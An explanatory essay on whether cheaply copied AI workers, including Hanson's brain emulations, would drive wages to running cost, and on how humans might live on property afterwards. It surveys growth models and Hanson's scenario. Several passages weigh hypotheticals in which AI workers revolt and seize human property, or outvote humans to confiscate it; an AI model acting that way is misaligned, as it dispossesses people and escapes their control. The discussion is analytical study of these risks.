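# Malthusian growth of AI populations and the property of humans

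## Copyable workers, subsistence wages and the question about human property

A Malthusian economy is one in which population grows until the typical worker earns just enough to stay alive. Nearly all humans lived in such economies until a few centuries ago. Some economists and philosophers now expect artificial intelligence to bring them back in a new form. They argue that if people can cheaply copy AI workers, meaning software minds of any design that do paid work, the number of these workers will rise until each earns only what it costs to run, which may be far too little for a human to live on. Nearly all workers would then be machines, nearly all of those machines would be poor, and humans would have to live on what they own. The most detailed account is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who expects humans to retire in comfort. Others start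 from the same premises and conclude that humans would lose everything.

### Malthus's mechanism

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus pointed to the United States, where food was plentiful and the population had doubled in twenty-five years. He took that as the pace of unchecked growth and thought harvests could not match it. Britain might double its food supply in the first twenty-five years, but he thought it could add at most the same amount in each later twenty-five-year period. If the island began with seven million people and enough food for them, a century of unchecked growth would bring the population to 112 million, but there would be food for only 35 million.

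In Malthus's account, the food supply limits population largely through the labour market. When workers earn more than a subsistence wage, which just covers a worker's upkeep, they can afford to marry and raise families, and the population grows. More labourers then look for work on the same land, so wages fall and food prices rise until raising a family is so hard that "population is at a stand". Cheap labour meanwhile encourages farmers to clear new ground, the harvest grows, wages rise a little and the cycle repeats. Wages keep returning to what economists call a Malthusian equilibrium, in which population has grown until the typical worker earns a subsistence wage. In such an economy, a better plough makes workers richer only until births catch up, leaving the country with more people who live about as badly as before.

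English records fit this picture well up to about 1600. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares real wages with population from 1250 onwards. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and wages rose substantially. Over the next century and a half, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300.

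### The human escape, and why copying closes it

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then rose by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by about 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Steam power also made production less dependent on land, because producing energy now required less of it. Productivity growth was modest by modern standards, but it was enough for output to outgrow population because births responded slowly to income. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and before the Industrial Revolution England needed more than a century to recover half of a population loss from plague.

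Later, fertility itself fell, and so far population growth has not returned rich humans to poverty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) attributes the failure of Malthus's forecast to faster economic growth and slower population growth than Malthus expected. The average number of births per woman worldwide was 3.31 in 1990 and is now 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity as a whole is probably already below replacement fertility, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as IntelliNews reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for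 the first time*.

Bostrom doubts that this would last for ever, even without AI. Some groups still want large families; the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, averaged nine children per woman. If living conditions stayed the same for long enough, people with such preferences would make up a growing share of the population. But that would take many generations, and living conditions change in the meantime.

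A copied AI worker needs no childhood or schooling. It starts with every skill of the original, so only its hardware has to be built. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect AI populations to change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations would in several centuries. Falling fertility would not slow this growth, because copying is an investment rather than a family decision. As long as an AI worker earns more than it costs to run, whoever pays for one more copy makes a profit. A few investors are enough to drive the growth, because copies of a single good worker could fill a whole occupation. The economist Bryan Caplan, otherwise a severe critic of Hanson, accepts this part of the argument. In an Econlib post on the day Hanson's book came out, Caplan called the Malthusian model "a colossal failure" for biological humans but granted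 that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson's argument depends on two assumptions, that enough minds are willing to be copied and that they have not banded together to avoid competing with one another. Governments could restrict copying. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination would prevent the fall in wages, but thinks the surveillance it requires would be hard to manage. Invention might also outrun population again for a while, as it did after 1600, with AI workers now doing much of the inventing. Copying removes the limits that slow births and small families place on population growth. Growth models are more useful than the history of England for judging whether technical progress could keep wages up without those limits.

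### Brain emulations and trained AI

Hanson's AI workers are brain emulations, or ems. Engineers would make an em by scanning a human brain and running a model of it, with the same connections, on a computer. The em would have the memories and mental habits of the person scanned. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from AI trained on data. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because it reproduces the internal causes of the person's behaviour, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

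Nobody is close to building a human em. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. No method can yet record the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the fruit fly's brain, and in 2026 the release of a new map of the male fly's nervous system prompted a wave of online demonstrations in which "virtual flies" played video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Trained AI systems, by contrast, exist now, and companies routinely run many copies of the same one.

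The wage part of the argument holds even if ems never arrive, as long as people can copy AI workers cheaply and those workers can do nearly everything a human worker can. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the case for AI in general without mentioning brain scans, and Shulman and Bostrom write about digital minds of every sort. In MIT IDE's interview *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson observed that machines very unlike humans might leave humans many jobs at which they are still better, whereas ems are so similar to humans that an em better at some jobs is probably better at almost all of them. Ems are close substitutes for human workers by definition, but for trained AI this is an extra assumption that has to be checked against what the systems can do.

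Most of what Hanson infers about character does depend on the workers being ems. An em would remember having been human. It might have human friends, resent being owned, and care about the law for the reasons people do. A trained AI worker might have none of these traits, or might have them only because a developer put them there. This difference matters a good deal to whether AI workers would respect human property.

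### Upkeep for a machine, and rent for a landowner

A human worker's upkeep consists of food, shelter and other bodily needs, while an AI worker's is its running cost, which covers hardware rental, energy, cooling and space. Hanson guesses that an em would spend about as much on renting its hardware as on the energy and cooling to run it. Nobody knows how low the total could go, but Shulman and Bostrom expect it to fall far below the cost of supporting a human brain and body. Computing hardware has a long record of getting cheaper, and food and housing have no comparable record. For an AI worker, a subsistence wage is one equal to its running cost, and a human who competes for the same job has to accept the same pay.

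In Malthus's England, farmland ran short. Economists call inputs such as land and sunlight fixed factors, because production needs them but investment cannot increase their supply. People can make more computers by building more factories, but the land the computers stand on is a fixed factor, and so, in the end, is the energy that reaches them.

In an invented example, one worker on a field brings in 10 sacks of grain. A second adds 8, a third 6, a fourth 4 and a fifth 2, because each newcomer has less land to work with. The workers are interchangeable, so the owner pays none of them more than the last one adds. If they are humans who need 4 sacks each to live, their number settles at four. The harvest is 28 sacks, of which wages take 16 and the owner keeps 12 as rent. If AI workers can do the same work at a running cost of 2 sacks each, a fifth worker adds enough to cover its running cost.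 The harvest rises to 30 sacks, but everyone's wage drops to 2, so wages take only 10 and the owner keeps 20. The humans can no longer live on their wages, the AI workers just cover their running costs, and the owner's rent rises by two thirds without any work on the owner's part.

The landowner is a rentier, someone who lives on income from property rather than work. If the Malthusian argument is right, every human who does well afterwards will be a rentier or depend on one through family, charity or a state that taxes property. Barnett puts the chance of human wages crashing below human subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three, but adds that this is a forecast about wages, not welfare. People could still live well on dividends, government payments and gifts.

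### Retirement or dispossession

Hanson is mostly optimistic about humans. They have to stop working, but they start out owning everything from which the new economy grows, and that economy grows extremely fast. He expects the human share of all wealth to fall while the total that humans own rises quickly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans kept 0.01 percent of all resources and digital minds took the rest, the result might be at least 90 percent as desirable, by ordinary human standards, as keeping everything. Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in automation, is similarly optimistic without assuming ems. Its *Life after work* predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, since people would still have investments, rents and government transfers.

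In a second post for Econlib (2016), Caplan finds Hanson's picture, taken at face value, even rosier than Hanson admits, and objects to calling humans "marginalized" in a world where they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Later in the post, he argues that if Hanson is right about the speed and number of ems, they will instead take it all by force while the first generation of humans is still alive. Caplan himself believes that employers would copy only docile people, and that ems, which he thinks are unlikely to be built, would threaten nobody. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, quoted in the online commentary *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom imagines an outcome between these extremes, in which most humans are idle and very poor rentiers who scrape by on savings or state subsidies amid extremely advanced technology.

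Humans could lose their property in three ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing against the others.

Caplan has the violent seizure of human property in mind. Ems that think much faster than humans would live through many generations in a calendar year, and any of those generations might revolt.

Humans could lose their property without violence, through taxation or legal confiscation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over "transfer payments and the system of property rights". Even an equal basic income for everyone could ruin humans, because each new batch of copies would add claimants, and the payment would sink towards what a machine needs to keep running. Economists call it expropriation when property is taken without the owner's consent or full payment, whether by force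 or by law.

Humans could also become poorer by being outbid, without anyone taking their property. Land that grows food can also hold computers, and Barnett notes that as AI workers multiply, they could push up the price of land until food becomes expensive for humans. Higher land prices would benefit people who own plenty of land but ruin tenants. People whose pensions are fixed in money would also lose, as would owners who sold early and spent the proceeds. Hanson's claim that humans are "collectively" rich therefore needs care, since many people own almost nothing except their ability to work. Hanson recognizes this problem and advises moving one's assets away from wages and making sure that everyone has property or insurance before the change comes, but this advice is easier to follow for people who already have savings.

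Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these outcomes to expect. Growth models show how copying affects wages and rents, and Hanson's scenario describes how such an economy might work from day to day. Calculations based on ownership shares show how much of the new wealth would reach humans, and physics limits how much land and energy there is to own. Arguments from natural selection, probability and game theory concern whether AI workers would leave human owners alone, and models from political economy concern what a poor majority would vote for. Other evidence comes from the history of rich minorities and from a small but growing set of experiments that put present AI systems under scarcity. Only the history and the experiments rest on observation, and neither comes from an economy run by copyable workers.

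## Growth models: what copying does to wages and rents

The economist David Ricardo warned in 1821 that machines able to replace workers could do great harm to wages, but machines have mostly raised wages since then. Any model in which copying drives wages down to running cost therefore has to explain why earlier machines raised them. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presented such a model in 2001, fifteen years before his book on ems.

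### Wages that follow the price of computers

Hanson treats the economy as a long list of jobs, each of which either a person or a computer can fill. A computer that takes over bookkeeping substitutes for the bookkeepers. It also complements everyone else, meaning that it makes their work worth more, because a firm with good accounts gets more out of its drivers and engineers. While computers hold only a few jobs, most people gain from them and wages rise with the economy. Once computers hold nearly all the jobs, hardly anyone still gains in this way.

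For the growth figures Hanson uses a simpler version with three inputs, which are labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K (factories, roads, training):

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, one percent more labour yields a quarter of a percent more output. The three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output (decreasing returns to scale). L counts humans and AI workers together, since in this version either can do the other's work.

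Investors build AI workers only when it pays. Someone who buys a computer gives up interest on the money, and the computer loses value as newer machines get cheaper. To cover both losses, its yearly earnings have to equal its price times the interest rate plus the rate at which computer prices fall, added together. In a hypothetical case, the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. Hardware for one AI worker costs $100,000, so it has to earn about $40,000 a year. If people will do the job for $30,000, nobody builds the AI worker. Two years later the hardware costs $50,000 and needs to earn only $20,000. Investors then add AI workers until competition pushes the wage down to $20,000, and from then on human wages halve every two years along with computer prices.

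Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent. Without AI workers, this economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months, because investors can build workers at a cost that keeps falling. Labour's total pay stays in proportion to output while pay per worker falls by 35 percent a year, so the workforce grows by about 80 percent a year, the sum of the two rates.

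Hanson calls these estimates conservative, mainly because technology in the model improves at a fixed pace however fast the economy grows. Letting it improve with experience makes growth explosive. But the model also overstates the speed of growth by assuming that capital never wears out and that factories can produce any number of new machines instantly. Hanson pointed out at the time that, if past growth trends continued, the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed, and world output still grows by a few percent a year.

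The fuller version of Hanson's model ranks many jobs by the size of humans' advantage over computers. Computers take over job by job, starting where that advantage is smallest, but the change can still be quick. If humans' advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the list as in the job a quarter of the way up, computers could go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. This assumes that output per human grows by 22 percent a year. Wages can rise through most of this period. Because the model predicts a long rise in wages before the fall, such a rise is not evidence that the fall will not come.

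### Crowding

In Hanson's model, wages drop because the competing worker gets cheaper to build. Barnett's 2025 essay reaches low wages by a route closer to Malthus, in which there are simply too many workers for the land. The equation is shorter:

Y = A·L^a·K^b, with a + b below 1

The part missing from the sum of a and b belongs to fixed factors such as land. As in the grain example, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, here the derivative of Y with respect to L:

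wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Since a is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more workers mean a lower wage unless K or A rises enough to offset this.

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, leaving 0.1 for land, and copying multiplies the workforce by a thousand. The table shows what happens for different amounts of new capital (the buildings, tools and machines that the workers use).

| Capital | Output | Wage | Return on each unit of capital | Land rent |
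|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 63 times | 6% of old level | 63 times | 63 times |
| 373 times | 373 times | 37% of old level | unchanged | 373 times |
| 1,000 times | 501 times | 50% of old level | 50% of old level | 501 times |

If capital stays fixed at first, the wage falls to about 6 percent of its old level. Each machine then earns 63 times what it did before, so investors would build more. If they stop when the return is back to normal, capital has grown 373-fold and the wage has recovered to 37 percent of its old level. If they continue until capital, too, has grown a thousandfold, the wage recovers to half its old level and land rent rises to about 500 times its old level. The wage never recovers fully because the supply of land is fixed.

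These numbers support the Malthusian argument less than they first appear to. Once capital has caught up, a thousandfold increase in workers only halves the wage, and doubling A, the level of technology, would restore it. Each further thousandfold increase needs only one more doubling. With capital growing in step and technology standing still, the workforce would have to grow by a factor of 10^20 for the wage to fall to a hundredth of its old level. If land's share were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a factor of about five million would be enough. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much land and other fixed factors matter. Land's share is an assumption of the equation, whose exponents hold it at a tenth however crowded the world becomes. If other inputs cannot easily replace land, its share will rise with crowding and wages will fall faster than in the table.

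Barnett responds to the point about technology by arguing that invention must run out eventually, whereas copying can continue until it is no longer profitable. That is probably true, but it gives little indication of when invention will run out. Barnett puts the chance of wages below human subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds are a personal judgement, not a result of the equation, and depend on Barnett's views about how soon AI workers will be able to do everything, how fast people will copy them and how long invention can keep ahead.

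### Constant returns and complements

A computer that runs an AI worker is an asset that somebody buys, so one could also count it as capital (K), and in Barnett's equation more K raises wages. Power looms, for example, replaced weavers, yet wages rose over the following century. The usual answer is that a loom needs someone to run it and an AI worker may not. The effect on wages depends on how completely the machine can do without people, whichever variable represents it.

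Comparative advantage is another common reply. If AI workers are a hundred times as good as humans at accounting but only twice as good at plumbing, it makes sense for humans to do the plumbing. This shows that humans would still have some work, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. It also usually assumes a fixed number of AI workers. If an AI plumber that is twice as good as a human costs less to run than the human costs to feed, people will make more copies of it.

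The economist Philip Trammell worked out in an EA Forum post which assumptions lead to lower wages. One is about returns to scale, meaning whether doubling all workers and machines doubles output or raises it by less because land does not double too. The other is whether AI workers are perfect substitutes for humans or the two still make each other slightly more productive. All six cases in the table assume that AI is abundant and can produce everything people consume.

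| If workers and capital both double, output... | AI replaces humans perfectly | Some complementarity remains |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages fall | unclear |
| doubles | unclear | wages rise |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Wages reliably fall only under decreasing returns. Trammell thinks that people who find the fall obvious have usually assumed decreasing returns without noticing. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a day's skilled work, power companies will charge what that work is worth. People who ask why anyone would hire a human at a decent wage when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour overlook this rise in price. With constant returns, adding robots is like adding people to a country that has room for them. Output grows, investors equip the newcomers, and the natural starting guess is that wages stay the same.

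In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes constant returns and an ever-growing stock of computing power that can do any job. Restrepo proves that each person's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, yet the total wage bill is higher than before AI. For the proof, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who wall themselves off and produce exactly as people did before AI. They could earn the old wages there. If markets are competitive, no such rearrangement can raise total output, so the workers must already be contributing at least as much outside the wall, and employers pay them for it.

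The wall does not work if the group needs land, because the group would have to rent fields from owners who could let them to data centres instead. Restrepo accepts that the wage result then breaks down. So the disagreement is about how much fixed factors matter. Trammell considers them a weak force, because only a small share of present output pays for natural resources, but adds that constant returns are a good approximation only while the economy is fairly close to its current state. An economy whose workforce has grown a millionfold would be very different. How much land and energy that workforce could obtain beyond Earth depends on physics.

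Wages can also fall with constant returns if investment shifts away from the tools that people use. Trammell describes an economy with two ways of producing things, one using only machines and one using people with equipment. When the machine-only method improves faster, investors move their money there. People are left with only the most essential tools, and their wages fall towards zero even though land has not run short. Trammell says that economists in particular tend to overlook this case. It can happen without Malthusian crowding and seems at least as likely as crowding to hurt wages in the next few decades, since developers have an obvious reason to put most of their effort into systems that work alone.

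Barnett commented under Trammell's post that its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly those in Barnett's own essay. The two differ mainly on how likely the conditions are. Barnett finds them fairly plausible, while Trammell gives no estimate in the post.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path wages take as well as where they end up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a human can. They divide work into very small tasks, rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do tasks higher up the ranking each year. Two opposing forces then act on wages. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks and makes labour less scarce, while investment fills the automated tasks with machines and makes the remaining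 human work more valuable. If automation outpaces investment by too much, some people must return to tasks that machines can already do, and the wage drops to what the equivalent machine earns.

They simulate four versions. In the first, which they call business as usual, the ranking of tasks has no upper limit, and each year machines take over about one percent of the tasks still left to people. Output grows by around 2 percent a year, and wages rise with it indefinitely. The next two versions are based on computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slowly at first and then collapse before the 20 years are over, after which the economy grows by 18 percent a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last version, machines rapidly take over a large block of tasks, but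 a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse again but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again.

A fall in wages therefore need not be permanent, and it can start while many tasks still need people. Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of the final wage level misguided. The calculation in effect fits a curve to today's economy, then changes one of the curve's two settings until machines replace people perfectly, while holding the second fixed. Nothing justifies holding the second setting fixed, and a different choice can give almost any final wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed when they discussed it. We can learn something about the race between automation and investment from the timing of the simulated collapse, but very little from its depth.

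Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that takes a tenth of output, the same share as in the worked example, and rerun business as usual. Wages now peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce at all, even though there are always tasks left that only humans can do. The fixed factor holds back investment, which can then no longer keep up with automation. They prove that this happens however long the tail of hard tasks is, as long as the share of automated tasks keeps approaching 100 percent.

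In a separate extension, Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, which reverses the result. Technology improves at an accelerating rate, output approaches infinity in finite time, and wages rise too. Restrepo also automates science but gets steady growth instead of an explosion, because new ideas become harder to find. AI already does a good deal of research, so we should take the optimistic extension seriously for the early years. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to limit both output and research eventually, but they have no model that combines automated research with fixed factors. Automated research could keep wages up for a while, perhaps a long while, but nobody has calculated when the limited supply of land would start to bring them down.

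Governments could also hold automation back. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest possible wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then restrain it. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced. A rival country that did not restrain automation would have an enormous advantage. Hanson sees much the same difficulty in any attempt to stop the copying.

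### Demand for human work

Hanson's 2001 model allows for some buyers wanting a human even when a machine does the job equally well. If work that only humans can do keeps even 5 percent of output, human wages rise with the whole economy, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. People who own nothing then get richer instead of starving.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that work in which a person's presence is part of what the customer pays for will remain a substantial part of the economy. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. People ate more as food got cheaper, but they spent most of the savings on other things. Imas expects cheap AI goods to have the same effect and to shift spending towards teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and craftspeople. In an experiment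 he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an AI-made one. This suggests that buyers don't quite believe an AI picture can be unique. Bids for prints are weak evidence about wages worldwide, and Imas concedes that labour's overall share of income may well shrink.

Trammell took the other side in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), after making the strongest possible case for human work. Suppose that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods at most 1. Labour's share of income still climbs towards 100 percent as machine-made goods pile up. Another doubling of those goods eventually adds almost nothing, while an evening with a live musician is worth as much as ever, so people shift their spending to the musician.

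Trammell doubts that this will happen, chiefly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that everyone would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Singers still get almost none of the money, because people now want cars and phones too, and no number of horses makes up for not having them. Only Coca-Cola can make its original drink, but the drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because rivals invented hundreds of others. AI workers would be very good at inventing new products. Human performers also compete for their audience's time, and if machine entertainment becomes good enough, people might not go to a human concert even if it were free.

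The Forethought essay also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found in American spending data that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. He found that labour's share of national income fell anyway, because new technology kept expanding the uses of machines. This is the closest evidence to a direct test, and it favours Trammell, though it covers only a few decades, when machines could not yet work without people. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Trammell and Imas in June 2026, Trammell called a negligible share for such work the "central prediction" but said it could go either way. Imas complained that nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved.

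In the same conversation, Patel raised a problem that matters more here than the size of the share. Only humans care whether a human makes the coffee. When a human customer pays a barista, the barista spends part of the money on machine-made goods, and little of that part returns to baristas because the machine side of the economy doesn't buy their services. Human service jobs therefore depend on a steady flow of income to humans from other sources. If humans lost their property, human workers would lose most of their customers.

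### Wages, labour's share and human income

Wages, labour's share and human income are easy to confuse. The wage is what an hour of work earns. Labour's share is the fraction of all income that goes to people as wages. Human income is everything people receive, including rent, dividends and government payments. In Restrepo's model, wages hold up while labour's share goes to zero, because the rest of the economy grows so large. In Hanson's model, wages fall while human income rises sharply.

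In the worked example, workers and capital both grow a thousandfold, and a tenant who lives by working earns half as much as before. Output grows 501 times and landowners receive a tenth of it, so their rent alone is 50 times the old economy's total output. Because rents have also risen 501 times, an hour of the tenant's work now rents a thousandth of the land it used to.

Restrepo has a more general version of this result. Even where land is scarce and wages fall, the sum of wages and land rents cannot be lower than before AI arrived because, as in the argument about the wall, people who took their land with them could still live as they used to. Restrepo concludes that AI cannot make humanity as a whole worse off, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is correct for the total, but, as with Hanson's claim that humans are collectively rich, a tenant gets none of the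 gain if the landlord collects it.

Redistribution could close the gap. Mechanize calculates that if American output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The company admits that people who own almost nothing might starve without such payments, but considers the risk small in rich democracies. Its calculation assumes that the government can tax the new wealth and that human citizens decide how to spend the revenue.

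None of the growth models explains who would own the new economy. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, a single household represents everyone and owns all the capital, so nobody can be a tenant. In Hanson's model, human income rises on the condition that humans keep a constant fraction of the capital, including a claim on what AI workers earn, as their owners or creditors. Nothing in the model keeps that fraction constant. Trammell and Patel, who have written together about inherited capital, expect extreme inequality among humans even if humans keep everything.

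The models also include no reason for owners to keep being paid. In each of them, every input earns what it adds to output and its owner receives the money, with no theft, confiscation or refusal to work. Imas told Patel that neither economist's models contain any political economy. A human landowner collects the 501-fold rent only as long as the AI workers, or whoever commands them, respect the landowner's property rights.

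## A detailed scenario: Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Someone has to pay for each new AI worker, but the growth models do not specify who, or why the workers would honour the debt. Hanson (1994) took up these questions in *If Uploads Come First*, seven years before he published his growth model. He asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy human brains before anyone could program human-level intelligence from scratch. In *The Age of Em*, published 22 years after the 1994 paper, he expanded this idea into a description of a whole society.

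### The contract lawyer

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who is already an em (he then used the word "upload"). She does not mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start with only her skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its earnings would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn far more than that, the copy can even start life in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware from an investor and repaying the loan from its wages.

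The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to her minimum. Hanson accepts that most ems might refuse such offers. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thousand em lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and 997 of them would not accept a copy that earned less than $60,000. The other three would accept $25,000, $22,000 and $20,000. Copies of those three multiply until pay falls to $25,000, when the first of them drops out, and copies of the other two keep multiplying until it falls to $22,000. The refusal of the 997 doesn't change the final wage, so they have to work for $22,000 or leave the trade to copies of two colleagues.

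Below $22,000 only one family of copies is left, and it has no reason to undercut itself. Hanson mentions that some families might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep prices up, and this family could hold the wage just under $22,000 that way. He therefore adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing copiers to make a conspiracy impossible, though they can still be a tiny minority.

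Other occupations follow even if no em has trained for them, because an em can borrow to learn any trade that pays enough above its minimum. Hanson expected some delays. Janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early ems would lack good bodies, and a thousand workers who think alike might do badly in creative trades.

The loans also provide humans with an income. In the 1994 essay, humans who own shares in the firms that lend to ems lose their wages but collect repayments from a fast-growing workforce. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," Hanson wrote. This works only if most people hold a mix of assets rather than relying on their ability to work, and if a large part of em wages goes to repaying loans. The law must also let lenders protect themselves, for example by refusing credit to every copy of an em that has deliberately defaulted. Hanson expected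 that many people would fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. He preferred taxing ems to banning them, but noted that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

### Clans, spurs and hot cities

For the book, Hanson assumed that ems are cheap to make and then applied standard findings from physics, computer science, economics and other social sciences, one topic at a time. When a question was open, he chose the most likely answer or one simple enough to analyse. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumed that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign ems beyond a limited set of tweaks.

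Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. In 1994 he thought copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. In the book, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as John. Their members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. They trust their own clan more than people now trust their families, and the clan borrows, buys, negotiates wages and takes legal responsibility on their behalf.

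Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. An em starts the day by making a copy for a particular task, often about an hour long, and the copy ends or retires when the task is done. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is lost. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon, not as a death. Ems that last longer work perhaps 12 hours a day, and most are near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, so an em running a thousand times faster than a human lives a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

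That is also the typical speed in the book. Over a very wide range, the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a fast em costs about the same per subjective hour as a slow one and finishes its work much sooner. But communication delays matter more at high speeds. A signal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which an em at a thousand times human speed experiences as a tenth of a second. Colleagues further apart than that would notice a lag in conversation, so ems crowd into a few enormous cities. Cooling pipes take up about half the volume of these cities, bringing in ice slurry and carrying away nearly boiling water, and some of the hardware runs as hot as that water. The ems hardly notice because they spend their leisure and most of their working time in comfortable virtual surroundings.

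### How poor the ems would be, and whether their lives would be good

Wages in this economy fall close to running cost but stay above it. Hanson expects that once engineers have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs, and found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. That range is wide, and *Book review*, on the Bayesian Investor website, asks whether Hanson means 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. In an unsigned comment under the review, someone who appears to be Hanson admits that the book should have been clearer and guesses that 10 percent is typical.

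The difference is large for anyone with a claim on those earnings. An em paid four times its running cost has three quarters of its wage left over, while an em paid 10 percent above running cost has only about an eleventh. Either surplus could add up to a fortune across billions of workers, but lenders could collect far more in the first case. Hanson also expects wages to take a growing share of world income, because workers become as easy to manufacture as machines. So humans who own only buildings and factories would miss much of the growth that lenders to ems would share in.

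Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to be alive. Their poverty need not involve hunger, pain, sickness, dirt or unexpected death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, leisure would be spectacular, and there would be little shame in being poor, since nearly everyone would be. An em that became too inflexible to compete, perhaps after a few subjective centuries, could retire and run very slowly at very low cost. Hanson also points out that near-subsistence wages are the historical norm.

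In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan replied that this would not comfort a parent whose child was about to earn such a wage, and that whoever created the ems could threaten them with pain. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that pain motivates people only in routine physical work, and that ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan's objection is stronger if ems could not quit. *Book review* questions whether ems are poor at all, since one could equally describe them as rich people with high living expenses.

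### What happens to the humans

The only wages left to humans come from serving other humans directly. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson writes that humans who have no assets, private charity, government transfers or talent for theft are "likely to starve".

His forecast is much better for humans as a group, who start out as the owners. Their share of total wealth shrinks because they invest less skilfully than ems and spend more of what their investments earn, but they still get richer. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 5%, humans would be 50 times as rich as before. They would live far from the em cities, supported by their investments in the em economy, and could watch em society only in recordings.

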